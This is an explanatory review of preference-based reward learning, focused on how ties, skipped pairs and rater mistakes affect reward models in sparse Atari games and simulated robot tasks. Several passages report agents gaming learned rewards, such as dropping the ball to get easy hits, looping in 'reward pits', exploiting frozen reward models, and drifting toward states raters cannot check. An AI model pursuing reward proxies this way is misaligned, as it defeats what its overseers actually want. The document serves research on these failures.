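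Ties from a random agent also tend to be less useful than later ones. Ibarz and colleagues note that an agent exploring at random reaches few of the game's situations, so the clips lack variety and the rater can't convey much by comparing them. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from comparisons that contain errors, gives this as a reason to train the agent before asking for any labels. The agent first earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states, which makes the early clips more varied. Ibarz and colleagues instead first trained most of their agents to imitate recordings of an expert player.

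A game can be hard to explore without producing many ties. *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) divided hard-to-explore Atari games into those with sparse rewards, such as Montezuma's Revenge, and those with dense rewards, such as Hero. Hero's dense rewards may explain why Ibarz and colleagues, who chose the game for its difficulty, did not list it among the games with a high share of ties.

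Ties can become more common as an agent improves. A bad Pong player loses points quickly, and each lost point is a reward of -1, so clips from early in training often contain a reward. An agent that has learned to return the ball but not to win the rally goes much longer without a point for either side, so more of its clips tie. The share of ties could drop again once the agent learns to score.

### When the game ends

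Even an agent that never scores can produce some decisive labels, because the oracle applies a penalty when an episode ends, in every game except Pong. In ordinary Atari training, the agent receives a signal when it loses a life or the game is over. Christiano and colleagues noticed that an agent can learn from this signal that dying is bad, without any feedback from a rater. They therefore hid the signal, making the game look like one continuous episode, and used the oracle's penalty instead. Ibarz and colleagues did the same.

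Suppose an agent earns nothing and its games last 1,000 steps. A random 25-step clip has a 2.5% chance of including the end of a game. In about 5% of pairs, exactly one clip includes an ending, and the oracle prefers the other clip. The tie share falls from 100% to 95%, and the first 500 comparisons contain about 24 decisive labels instead of none. But all of those labels teach the model to avoid the end of the game, so an agent could satisfy them by standing in a safe corner. Counting decisive labels can therefore overstate a data set's usefulness if nearly all of them are about the same event.

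### Progress that the score ignores

A person can prefer one clip to another even when neither earns any points. The instructions for the 2017 experiments asked raters to pick the clip "in which better things happen", so a rater who sees the agent climbing towards a key can choose that clip even though the oracle would report a tie. Knox and colleagues list chess, Go and football as tasks in which the reward stays constant until the end. An oracle that adds up rewards would call almost every pair of clips from the middle of a chess game a tie, but a decent player would often see that one side was improving its position.

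The driving game Enduro shows how much this can help. Random exploration rarely gets the agent past another car, so the agent learns slowly from the true score and from the oracle's labels. In the 2017 experiments, human raters rewarded progress towards passing, and the agent trained on their judgments did better than one trained with the same algorithm directly on the game's score.

A person can also see a tie where the oracle picks a winner, as with the one-point differences in Enduro. In Qbert, the agent earns points by changing the colour of tiles. Ibarz and colleagues found that the reward model trained on human labels didn't capture small differences over short periods, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while the oracle's labels did. How the human tie share compares with the calculated one therefore depends on whether the game's visible progress is larger or smaller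 than the steps in its score.

Breaking ties by visible progress is risky because the reward model also learns the rater's idea of progress. In the 2018 experiments, human raters for Pong and Breakout prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points. Most clips of a rally contain no points, so hitting the ball is a natural way to judge them. But the resulting reward models sometimes made it worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball on purpose, because the restart gave it an easy hit.

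## What happened when reward models were trained on sparse-reward games?

In 2018 experiments, Ibarz and colleagues found that agents learning only from comparisons made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. They got agents to play either game well only after adding recordings of an expert player.

Each agent in the nine-game experiment played for 50 million steps, split into 500 rounds with new comparisons after each one. A full run used 6,800 labels, 500 of them collected before the main rounds began. Other runs used a half, a quarter or a sixth as many labels. The rater was usually the synthetic oracle.

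The researchers compared four set-ups, which gave quite different results in the two sparsest games.

| Set-up | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons only | No progress | No progress |
| Imitation of the expert only | Worse than demonstrations plus comparisons | Better than demonstrations plus comparisons |
| Demonstrations plus comparisons | Better than imitation | Much worse than imitation |
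| Demonstrations, comparisons and automatic labels | Better again, about 3,000 points | Far better, about 52,000 points |

### Too few winners, or an agent that never scores?

Comparisons alone probably failed for two reasons. If almost every pair is a tie, the reward model has very few decisive labels from which to learn what earns points. And if the agent never reaches a reward, it can't learn how to get one, however good the reward model is. Each problem makes the other worse, because an agent that never reaches the key produces no clips of reaching it, and a reward model trained without such clips can't guide the agent to the key.

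The experiment doesn't separate the two causes, because agents without demonstrations had both problems and demonstrations eased both. A cleaner test would give an untrained agent a reward model that had already learned from expert play. Another would start the agent from demonstrations but train the reward model only on labeled clips of random play.

Some of the results still help to separate the causes. In Montezuma's Revenge, the difficulty of reaching a reward could have been enough to stop progress. Salimans and Chen report that random actions reach a reward about once in half a million steps, so a random agent would find around 100 rewards in 50 million steps. Even an agent that could see the true score would have little to learn from. On average, the labelled clips would contain less than one of those rewards, which makes learning from comparisons considerably harder still.

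Extra labels didn't make up for poor exploration. Without demonstrations, going from 1,133 labels to 6,800 brought no progress in either game, and more labels also didn't help in Hero. With demonstrations, performance improved in all three games as the number of labels grew. Labels seem to have become useful once the agent reached parts of the game where clips differed in ways that mattered.

Private Eye is the best evidence that poor labels alone can hurt performance. An agent that only imitated the expert played fairly well, but its score fell sharply when Ibarz and colleagues added comparisons. Poor exploration can't easily explain the drop, because the agent could already reach rewards. More likely, the reward model had learned too little from its few decisive labels, and reinforcement learning then made the agent lose the good behaviour it had copied.

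### Starting from an expert's play

The demonstrations came from an expert game tester. The five recorded games of Montezuma's Revenge total about 20 minutes of play, and the five of Private Eye about 12. By comparison, a person needs about nine hours to give 6,800 labels at the assumed rate of 750 an hour. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single game, improved the results significantly.

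The agent learned with deep Q-learning from demonstrations, an algorithm that estimates how much future reward each action will bring and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. Before the main rounds, training pushes the estimate for the expert's action above the estimates for all other actions by a fixed margin. The agent can then roughly follow the expert's route before the reward model has had any training on the game. Its clips should contain more rewards than a random agent's, so fewer of them should tie.

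The demonstrations stayed in the agent's memory for the whole run, and training kept pushing the agent to copy the expert. When the researchers phased out that push, scores improved in Enduro, where the expert played rather badly, but dropped in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learned rewards evidently weren't enough to keep the agent on a good route in those two games.

Imitation was also fragile. At one point, the blanked-out score display was in a slightly different position in the expert's recordings than in the agent's own frames. This mismatch reduced the agent's scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations.

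### Turning likely ties into wins

The same recordings also provide automatic labels for training the reward model. Each of the 500 initial pairs contains two clips of the agent. The system pairs each of those clips with a random clip from the demonstrations and records the demonstration as the winner. This produces 1,000 additional decisive labels without asking the rater anything.

Suppose 95% of the initial pairs are ties. The reward model then starts with 25 decisive labels out of 500. Adding the automatic labels gives it 1,025 out of 1,500, and the share of ties falls from 95% to 32%. If 95% of the rater's labels over a full run were also ties, the automatic labels would raise the total number of decisive labels from 340 to 1,340.

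Many of these labels differ from the ones the oracle would have given. If the expert is crossing a later room while the agent stands in the first one, and neither earns points, the oracle would label the clips a tie. The automatic label marks the expert's clip as better, so training raises the predicted reward for the later room. The agent can then collect reward for reaching that room long before it earns any points. This works if the expert's route eventually leads to more points.

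Automatic labels improved the scores in Private Eye, Hero and Montezuma's Revenge. The agents in the comparison all had demonstrations, so the improvement came from changing the reward model's data. This suggests that a shortage of informative labels was part of the problem, but the content of the labels may have mattered as well as the number of decisive ones, because the automatic labels also carried information about where the expert went. Ibarz and colleagues also asked for labels on pairs of demonstration clips, hoping to cover more of the game, but performance didn't change.

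The method relies on the expert being better than the agent. In Breakout, a good player breaks through the wall and bounces the ball around behind it. The expert never did this and averaged only 38 points, and the automatic labels hurt the agent. The damage might have been greater if the system had kept generating these labels throughout training, but it used only clips from the agent's initial play, so it never marked an improved agent's clip as the loser.

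### How the scores compare

The next table compares the agents' scores with those of agents that used the same algorithm with the game's true score. The learned-reward agents had the full set of labels from the synthetic oracle plus automatic labels. The loss column shows the reward model's loss alongside its floor, the lowest loss possible given the share of ties. Ibarz and colleagues don't specify which set-up the losses come from and don't comment on the loss for Pong.

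| Game | Loss against its floor | Score with learned rewards | Score with true reward | Expert's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | Fairly close | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Private Eye | Fairly close | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| BeamRider | Fairly close | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | Fairly close | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Hero | 50% to 100% above | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
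| Qbert | 50% to 100% above | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 50% to 100% above | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |
| Enduro | Over four times | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Pong | - | 19 | 11 | -8 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent trained on learned rewards scored about 65% as much as the agent trained on the true reward, and in Private Eye it scored higher. These are good results given that the labels covered less than 1% of the agent's experience, while the other agents received the true reward at every step. But both agents had help from an expert's demonstrations, and both fell well short of the expert. The Private Eye result may owe a lot to imitation, which is hard to beat in that game even with the true reward. Automatic labels reward the agent for resembling the expert, which may have kept it close to the demonstrations.

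When ties are very common, a model can get close to the minimum loss by giving every clip the same score, so a loss near the minimum is weak evidence of learning. The researchers also plotted learned reward against true reward, which is a better check. In Montezuma's Revenge, a reward model from a successful run with synthetic and automatic labels matched the true reward reasonably well.

In Enduro, by contrast, players earn points continuously, so ties are rare. The model's loss was more than four times the floor, which also limits the share of ties. If the model did no worse than one that scores every clip equally, its loss was at most 0.693, so the floor was below 0.173 and fewer than 25% of the labels were ties. Despite the poor fit, the agent scored nearly twice as much as the expert. It scored even more without demonstrations, about 1,600 points.

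Seaquest had the largest shortfall, and its main problems had little to do with ties. The agent never learned to bring its submarine up for air, because the extra time to shoot enemies outweighed the small penalty for the game ending. The labels also didn't show how much more it is worth to collect all the divers and take them to the surface, since comparing 10 points with 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 with 100.

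Even a reward model from a successful run could fail when used to train a new agent. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward models from their best runs, stopped updating them, and trained new agents on the rewards they predicted. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents performed much worse than those in the original runs. They found behaviour that the reward model overrated, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. During normal training, new labels could correct such errors once the behaviour appeared in clips. A sparse game therefore needs useful comparisons throughout training, not just in the initial batch.

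### What human raters added

Human raters' labels mostly worked no better than the oracle's, although humans should have had an advantage in sparse games because they can see progress that the score doesn't reflect. Contractors labelled clips from agents that had demonstrations but no automatic labels. Their labels worked better than the oracle's in BeamRider, about as well in most other games, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

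In Montezuma's Revenge, the raters tried to punish deaths, which don't lower the game score, and the agent became passive. This was a natural way to judge the clips, and the raters probably thought they were supposed to do it. Christiano and colleagues told their own Atari raters that a clip in which the agent dies is "definitely bad". When neither clip contains a reward, a death may be the only clear difference between them. But the agent has to risk dying to reach the key, and if most of the decisive labels are about deaths, standing still looks like a good choice.

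Penalties for dying don't always have this effect. The synthetic oracle also applied one at the end of an episode, and its labels produced better play. The difference may be due to the strength of the penalty or how many of the labels were about it.

Raters also preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues found that this created "reward pits", where the agent kept repeating a fruitless behaviour. Suppose each step right earns 1 point and each step left earns nothing. An agent can walk ten steps right and ten steps back, collecting 10 points per lap and ending where it started. If each step left subtracted 1 point, a lap would earn nothing. Comparing two short clips shows that walking right is better, but not whether the agent has already been there.

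The same instinct had helped in Enduro in 2017, when raters rewarded progress towards passing another car, because a player who gets closer to a car usually passes it. In Montezuma's Revenge, walking in a promising direction can easily end at a wall or a skull. So when neither clip scores points, a human preference is better than a tie only if the progress it rewards leads to points.

### A few wrong clicks among many ties

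Human raters also made mistakes on 5% to 10% of labels. To measure the effect of mistakes alone, the researchers added errors to the oracle's labels at various rates. Error rates of 5% to 10% made little difference in most games but seriously hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes and attempts to guide the agent therefore both contributed to the poor human result there. With only one human run for each schedule, it's hard to say which mattered more.

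One possible reason is that occasional mistakes on ties add up when ties are common. In the illustrative table below, raters name a random winner on 5% of true ties and label every other pair correctly.

| Tie share | True winners per 1,000 pairs | False winners per 1,000 pairs | False winners as a share of all decisive labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 700 | 15 | 2% |
| 60% | 400 | 30 | 7% |
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 49% |
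| 98% | 20 | 49 | 71% |

If 95% of pairs are ties and the rater wrongly picks a winner in 5% of those ties, almost half the decisive labels are false. Out of 6,800 comparisons, the rater would produce 340 correct decisive labels and 323 false ones. The same error rate would matter little in a game where 30% of pairs are ties.

False winners do less harm than you might expect from these numbers if they favor each side equally often, because they then cancel out on average, as coin-flip labels do. But there are so few true winners that they may not outweigh accidental patterns in the false ones. If raters happen to pick the ladder over the ledge in six out of eight mistaken labels, the reward model may learn to score ladders highly, and there may be only a handful of labels about the key to correct it. Consistent mistakes are worse because they don't cancel out, however many labels are collected.

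The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly. Ibarz and colleagues report only overall mistake rates, without separating errors on ties from errors on clear winners. Private Eye also had a high share of ties, but they don't single it out as sensitive to mistakes. That may be because they ran the test without automatic labels, and in that set-up the Private Eye agent did badly even when the labels had no mistakes.

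### Later experiments on sparse rewards

Later researchers made progress on sparse-reward tasks by changing who compares the clips, how the agent explores, or how demonstrations are added to the data. None of the studies below repeats the 2018 tests on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, so they don't show how much better a newer method would do in those two games.

The closest parallel comes from NetHack, a dungeon game with very long episodes and rare rewards. *Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to compare pairs of short messages that the game displays, such as one about a staircase and one about solid stone. The language model could pick either message or neither, and a reward model was then trained on 500,000 pairs. The language model had enough background knowledge of the game to prefer the staircase, although finding one earns no points by itself. Pairs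 that an oracle comparing only points would have called ties could therefore produce decisive labels.

One task is to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. Agents trained on both the learned reward and the game's own reward succeeded about 30% of the time without any demonstrations, but this result needs some caution because agents can complete the task in unintended ways. Two other tasks required reaching the third or fourth level. Agents trained on the game's reward alone never succeeded at these, and adding a bonus for unfamiliar situations didn't help. Agents trained on only the learned reward made significant progress on both tasks, and more when they also received the game's reward.

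Klissarov and colleagues also divided the reward for a message according to how often it had already appeared in the episode. An agent therefore received less each time it repeated the same event, which addresses the reward-pit problem.

They gave ties and "can't tell" answers the same label. The language model could choose neither message when it was uncertain, which reduces mistaken labels, but they stored that answer as a label split evenly between the two messages. The system automatically recorded a tie when two messages were identical, which happened in about 5% to 10% of pairs. The reward model therefore learned to give equal scores both to messages that were equally good and to messages that the language model couldn't compare. They discarded a pair only if they failed twice to extract a valid answer.

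The *Motif* data came from agents trained on NetHack's regular score, which provides frequent rewards, so the result is weaker evidence about tasks that have no such score. In *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) avoided the need for such data by labelling messages from the agent's own play during training. On three sparse tasks, agents with only the game's reward failed completely, while agents that also had the learned reward made good progress.

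Zheng and colleagues tried pairwise comparisons, with ties stored as half-half labels, and a simpler method in which the language model labelled each message as helpful or unhelpful. Comparisons brought no significant gain over the simpler labels. They suggest this may be because their agents saw only the early part of the game, where messages vary little. Still, if a rater can judge single events, asking about them one at a time avoids ties altogether. On the sparse tasks, Zheng and colleagues' agents also received the game's reward, which the 2018 agents never did. The *Motif* agents that went down the dungeon using only the learned reward are closer to the 2018 condition, although their training data depended on the regular score.

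Other researchers have focused on exploration. In *Preference-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Exploration*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) call learning from preferences inefficient and impractical for long tasks with sparse rewards. They use preferences to steer exploration directly, without training a separate reward model, and report better results than several existing methods on hard exploration tasks. *UBP2* (2026) keeps the reward model but steers the agent towards behaviour with high predicted reward or uncertain predictions. It also asks the rater about clips that combine the two. On most of the simulated robot-arm tasks tested, agents succeeded earlier than with the comparison methods.

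Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, developed a method similar to automatic labels. Throughout training, it ranks good demonstrations above all of the agent's behavior and can rank failed demonstrations below the agent's behavior. The reward model learns from these rankings and ordinary comparisons at the same time. On four simulated control tasks, the method clearly beat the usual approach of learning from demonstrations first and comparisons afterwards.

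Their demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so they were probably hard to outperform. With a weak expert, permanent rankings could cause the same problem as the Breakout demonstrations. The experiments also had no tie labels. The simulated rater chose winners at random, with probabilities based on the difference in true reward, so when two clips had equal reward, it still picked a winner, with each clip equally likely.

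## Should an unclear pair be kept, thrown away or forced to a choice?

When a pair of clips has no clear winner, a developer can keep it with a 50/50 label, discard it, or make the rater choose anyway. The best option depends on why the rater was unsure and how many labels the developer has.

Suppose a rater sees 100 pairs that all have the same small difference in quality, and would pick the better clip in 60 of them if forced to choose. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 60% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 0.41.

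| Treatment | What it assumes | Score difference the model learns | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-half label | The clips are equally good | 0 | The small real difference |
| Discard | The missing pairs don't matter | None from these pairs | Everything the rater could have said about them |
| Forced choice | Slight leanings are informative | 0.41, give or take 0.4 | Accuracy, since 40 labels name the worse clip |

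Forcing a choice is the only treatment that can recover the small difference, but 100 answers are barely enough to tell it from zero. With 2,500 answers the margin of error would shrink to 0.08. A forced choice therefore makes more sense for a large dataset than for the few thousand labels of an Atari run. It also works only if the raters' leanings reflect quality. If unsure raters tend to pick the clip with more movement, extra labels only train the model more firmly to reward movement.

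A half-half label is accurate if the rater found the two clips about equal, but it can be badly wrong if the rater couldn't judge them. For example, if the rater can't see that the pendulum is upright in one clip and flat in the other, the correct score difference might be 4, yet a half-half label pulls the two scores together almost as strongly as a tie ever can. Discarding such a pair is safer, but if raters are confused more often in some situations than in others, discarding leaves the confusing situations underrepresented in the training data.

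### When discarding "can't tell" answers biases the data

If every pair is equally likely to get a "can't tell" answer, discarding those answers just makes the dataset smaller. Otherwise, it also leaves the pairs that confuse raters most underrepresented. Suppose a fifth of all clips show a crowded screen, and raters answer "can't tell" for 70% of pairs that include a crowded clip but only 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 random pairs, 360 include a crowded clip, and only 108 of those get a label. If the same number of "can't tell" answers were spread evenly across all pairs, 258 would get one. The overall discard rate is 28% in both cases, so the gap can't be detected from it.

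The reward model still scores crowded screens, but mostly by extrapolating from what it learned elsewhere. The agent is then trained to get high scores. If the scores for crowded screens are too high, the agent will tend to end up there, where raters can't correct the model because they can't follow what is happening.

A worse bias arises when "can't tell" depends on which clip would have won. The 2017 instructions told raters to prefer a visible, upright pendulum to one that was off the screen. If raters answered "can't tell" when the visible pendulum had fallen, and those answers were discarded, hidden pendulums would appear in the data only as losers, even if half of them were upright. More labels of the same kind wouldn't fix this. The bias might even be useful here, since it discourages the agent from going where nobody can check its work, but a developer who never looked at the discarded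 answers wouldn't know about it.

Qbert may have had this problem if its short clips confused raters.

### The simulated teachers of B-Pref

The best-known comparison of these treatments comes from Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for methods that learn from comparisons. They thought it unrealistic to test such methods only on perfect labels, so they wrote a synthetic oracle with adjustable faults, which they call a simulated teacher. It handles each pair in four steps:

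1. If both clips' true totals are below a skip threshold, the program discards the pair.
2. Otherwise, if the totals differ by less than an equal threshold, it returns a half-half label.
3. Otherwise it picks a winner at random, with probabilities from the Bradley-Terry model. A "rationality constant" multiplies the difference in totals, so a high constant makes the better clip almost certain to win. The program can also give later steps in a clip more weight.
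4. It then flips the label with a fixed probability, to imitate a mistake.

Lee and colleagues compared a perfect teacher, Oracle, with five others that each have one fault.

| Teacher | Fault | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Discards pairs in which both clips do badly | Threshold of 10% of an average clip's reward |
| Equal | Gives close pairs a half-half label | Threshold of 10% of an average clip's reward |
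| Mistake | Flips labels | 10% of labels |
| Stoc | Picks winners at random, favouring the better clip | Rationality constant of 1 |
| Myopic | Gives earlier steps less weight | Weight falls by 10% for each step further back |

(The appendix lists the Mistake rate as 0, but this is evidently a misprint, since the main text gives 0.1.)

Rewards differ in scale from task to task, so the two thresholds follow the agent's own performance:

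threshold = 0.1 × (steps in a clip / steps in an episode) × the agent's average return per episode

If an agent averages 600 points over 1,000 steps, a 50-step clip earns 30 points on average, and the threshold is a tenth of that, or 3. The Equal teacher would call 31 against 29 a tie because the totals differ by less than 3, but it would name a winner for 31 against 27. The Skip teacher would discard a pair with totals of 2 and 1 because both are below 3. When the agent improves to 900 points, the threshold rises to 4.5.

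### Imperfect labels that helped, and wrong ones that hurt

The benchmark has four tasks. In two, Walker and Quadruped, simulated robots with two and four legs respectively learn to walk. In the other two, a robot arm presses a button or sweeps an object into a target area. Lee and colleagues ran each condition ten times. They used PrefPPO, an updated version of the 2017 method, and PEBBLE, which rescores the agent's past experience whenever the reward model changes.

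On Quadruped, one of the harder tasks, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the perfect labels did. The Mistake and Stoc teachers, which can name the wrong winner, often produced poor agents.

The researchers show the sizes of these effects only in charts, but *RIME* gives figures from its own runs with the same kinds of teacher. The table shows average scores on Quadruped over five runs. MRN is another method that learns from comparisons, and the RIME method is designed to filter out wrong labels.

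| Method | Oracle | Equal | Skip |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 620 | 743 | 776 |
| RIME | 678 | 784 | 756 |
| MRN | 683 | 667 | 653 |

Two of the three methods did better with ties or skipped pairs than with perfect labels, and the third, MRN, did slightly worse. Scores also varied a lot between runs. PEBBLE's scores with perfect labels had a standard deviation of 194, so its 123-point gain from the Equal teacher is only a little larger than the standard error of the difference, about 100. A benefit from ties or skipped pairs is plausible, but it may well depend on the method.

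One possible reason is that a perfect teacher picks a winner even when one clip earned 30.1 points and the other 30.0. A half-half label keeps the model from pushing their scores apart. The Skip teacher's advantage needs a different explanation. Skipping may help because comparing two clips of a robot lying on the floor teaches the model little about walking.

The harm from wrong labels is much clearer. With 2,000 labels on Quadruped, the RIME method scored 484 when 10% of the labels were flipped, 400 at 20% and 117 at 30%. Softening the labels didn't help much. Lee and colleagues found only marginal gains on Walker when they replaced each target of (1, 0) with (0.95, 0.05), which resembles the 10% allowance for random answers but changes the target instead of the prediction. In the *RIME* paper, with 30% of labels flipped, PEBBLE's Quadruped score was about the same with softened labels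 (117) as without them (125).

The Mistake teacher probably exaggerates the harm of forcing a choice, because it flips labels on obvious pairs as often as on close ones. Stoc is a better guide because its errors, like a person's, fall mostly on close pairs. With a rationality constant of 1, it picks the better clip 73% of the time when the totals differ by one point and 95% when they differ by three. Comparing Equal with Stoc is roughly like comparing a tie button with a forced choice, and Equal generally gave better results. The reward model's formula assumes the kind of randomness that Stoc adds, so the errors should average out with enough labels, but a few thousand evidently weren't enough.

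### Two traps for anyone with sparse rewards

None of these results come from sparse-reward tasks. Lee and colleagues excluded such tasks because they pose additional problems, such as exploration, and left them for future work. Two details of the benchmark make it risky to apply the findings to sparse-reward tasks.

The Skip rule discards pairs in which neither clip shows the desired behaviour. In Montezuma's Revenge, those are the pairs in which nobody takes a key, which the Atari researchers kept as ties. Good results for the Skip teacher don't show that a "can't tell" button is harmless, because the rule has nothing to do with confusion. They also don't show that a sparse game can do without its ties. At a tie share of 95%, discarding the empty pairs would leave 340 labels out of 6,800, and no half-half labels to stop the model from scoring ladders above ledges. This is easy to miss because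 the paper's discussion of its results describes Skip as dropping pairs with "similar behaviors", which is closer to the Equal rule.

Readers can also be misled by the formula for the perfect teacher, which picks the first clip if its total is higher and the second clip otherwise, even when the totals are equal. Lee and colleagues write that earlier work, including both Atari papers, used this teacher, but the Atari oracle reported equal totals as ties.

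With dense rewards the difference hardly matters, because two clips almost never earn exactly the same amount. In a sparse game, forcing a choice would probably do real damage, although this is an inference from the formula that the benchmark did not test. If neither clip earns any reward in 95% of 500 initial pairs, 475 labels would be arbitrary and only 25 would reflect a real difference. If the clips were in random order, those 475 labels would be random. If the newer clip always came second, the model would learn to score the agent's most recent behavior higher.

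Switching to the Equal teacher wouldn't necessarily solve this. It labels a pair half-half only when the difference in reward between the two clips is below a threshold, set at a tenth of the agent's average reward per clip. For an agent that never scores, the threshold is zero, and a difference of zero is not below it. That agent would therefore get no half-half labels, although nearly every pair is a tie.

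*To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, August 2026) still uses these rules to make noisy labels for simulated robots that adapt to many different users. It sets the skip threshold, the equal threshold and the mistake rate each to 0.1, and applies every fault at once. It measures the thresholds against the average clip in a fixed collection of recorded behaviour, so they don't drop to zero when the current agent does badly.

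The order of the steps then matters, because the skip rule comes first and removes pairs of poor clips before the equal rule can record them as ties. In a sparse game, this combined teacher would discard every empty pair. Kim and Choi also have a faultless oracle, which labels the first clip as the winner when totals are equal. Their users' satisfaction varies smoothly with quantities such as speed, so exact ties should be rare in their data, but someone who copied the code into a sparse game would have the same problem as with B-Pref.

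### How well people judge close pairs

Simulated teachers are only useful if their faults resemble those of people. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) tested for this resemblance in *S-EPOA* by showing people pairs of 1.5-second clips of simulated robots and asking which robot did the task better. They grouped the pairs by the difference in true reward and collected 60 answers for each difference. The smaller the difference, the less often people's choices agreed with the true reward.

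The raters were the researchers themselves, who knew the tasks well, so other people might do worse. Sixty answers also give only a rough estimate. If people agree with the true reward 80% of the time, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points.

In *CLARIFY*, Mu, Hu and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test but let people skip pairs they found unclear. The total rewards in a pair differed by 300, 100 or 10 points for two robot-arm tasks, and by 30, 10 or 1 for a walking robot. When the difference was small, people skipped more pairs and judged the rest less accurately.

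A skip button therefore removes only some of the doubtful answers. In another of their tests, on the walking robot, people skipped 47% of the pairs that a standard method had picked, and their answers on the rest still disagreed with the true reward a third of the time. Discarding unclear pairs and forcing a choice are more similar in practice than they seem, because people who can skip still guess fairly often.

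Non-experts may disagree with the true reward even more. In *RIME*, five students with no robotics background judged clips of the hopping robot after being told only that it should do backflips. Nearly 40% of their answers contradicted a hand-written reward function. Some of those answers may not have been mistakes, though. The reward function came from Christiano and colleagues, who thought the backflips it produced looked worse than those learned from human comparisons.

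### Why the most uncertain pairs are often unclear

To get more out of each answer, many methods select the pairs on which several reward models disagree most. Mu and colleagues proved that, under simplified assumptions, this selection rule favours pairs with nearly equal rewards, because the Bradley-Terry curve is steepest where the score difference is zero.

Suppose two reward models misestimate every score difference by 1, one too high and the other too low. If the true difference is 0, they predict a 73% and a 27% chance that the first clip wins. If the true difference is 4, they predict 99% and 95%. The score errors are the same size in both cases, but the predicted probabilities differ far more for the pair that a person would also find hard to judge.

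The proof assumes that the models are right on average and make errors of the same size on every pair. This is unlikely to hold early in training. The models may disagree about a pair because none of them has learned that keys matter, even though a person would see the answer at once. As they learn such things, more of the remaining disagreement should come from pairs that are close.

Mu and colleagues measured the effect in 2025 with a simulated rater that skipped a pair if the two clips' total rewards differed by less than half of an average clip's reward. This is almost the opposite of B-Pref's Skip rule, because it discards close pairs whether the clips are good or bad. The table shows the share of pairs the rater could judge with a method that picked pairs by disagreement, a plain baseline without that step, and Mu and colleagues' own method, CLARIFY.

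| Task | Picked by disagreement | Plain baseline | CLARIFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 32% | 47% | 76% |
| Hammering a nail | 13% | 50% | 63% |
| Sweeping an object | 26% | 37% | 69% |
| Walking | 16% | 36% | 47% |

If raters must choose a winner for unclear pairs, selecting pairs by disagreement can produce many wrong labels. The simulated rater in *S-EPOA* chooses at random when two episodes' rewards are close. At the setting that treated the most pairs as too close to call, it could properly judge only 24% to 36% of the pairs selected by disagreement. Half of its random answers would be wrong, so 32% to 38% of all labels would be wrong. RIME largely failed on Quadruped at around that error rate, although errors on close pairs should do less harm than errors on obvious ones.

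But a method that produces more unclear pairs can still train a better agent. On Quadruped, with a budget of 2,000 questions, Lee and colleagues found that picking uncertain pairs led to more ties (half-half labels) from their Equal teacher than picking at random, but also to higher returns. They suggest that uncertain pairs give the reward model a lot of information. There were fewer decisive labels, but each one probably corrected an error in the model. The ties may have helped too, since a tie on a pair that the models disagree about corrects at least some of them.

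### Picking pairs that raters can tell apart

A better approach may be to look for pairs that are uncertain for the model but clear to the rater. The method in *S-EPOA* starts by training the agent to behave in many distinct ways, called skills, before anyone gives it feedback. It then ranks possible pairs by

(1 + difference in the skills' expected reward) × (1 + disagreement between the reward models)

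with both quantities scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A pair ranks highest if the two skills should earn very different rewards and the models still disagree about the clips. Compared with picking by disagreement alone, this raised the share of pairs that the simulated rater could judge from 33% to 48% for a running cheetah and from 24% to 46% for a running two-legged robot. The gains for a four-legged robot were only two or three percentage points.

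CLARIFY works with a fixed set of recorded clips. It uses skipped pairs to help choose what to ask raters next, but does not train its reward models on them. A neural network turns each clip into a list of numbers, which acts as a position on a map. Training moves two clips apart if a rater could choose between them and closer together if the rater skipped the pair. It also keeps winners near other winners and losers near other losers. The method then looks for pairs at distances where clear answers have been more common than skipped ones, and from those picks the pairs on which the reward models' predictions differ most.

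Mu and colleagues tried this on the walking task, again acting as the raters themselves. They did three runs of 100 questions for each method.

| Measure | CLARIFY | Picked by disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that people could judge | 63% | 53% |
| Answers that agreed with the true reward | 87% | 67% |
| Agent's average return | 421 | 266 |

CLARIFY improved the accuracy of the labels more than it raised the share of pairs that were judged. Out of 100 questions, it got about 55 correct labels and 8 wrong ones, compared with about 36 correct and 18 wrong when pairs were picked by disagreement. The more accurate labels probably account for much of the difference in return, although three runs are too few to say how large the advantage would usually be.

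When Mu and colleagues picked only the clearest pairs for the simulated rater to compare, the success rate fell from 78% to 61% for turning a dial and from 68% to 49% for sweeping an object. They think the chosen pairs were too similar to one another. If every pair compares a robot that sweeps the object in with one that misses it completely, raters can answer easily, but the model learns little about how to tell a good attempt from a slightly better one.

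## Can a tie be modelled as an outcome of its own?

P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published a version of the Bradley-Terry model with a tie outcome in 1967, and Roger Davidson published another in 1970. Both versions give the probabilities that the first item wins, that the second wins, and that the two tie, with one extra parameter for how readily raters call ties. When raters do call ties, these models describe their choices better than Bradley-Terry does. It's less clear that they train better reward models than half-half labels do, because the main experiments compared them with treatments of ties other than half-half labels.

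### What Bradley-Terry leaves out

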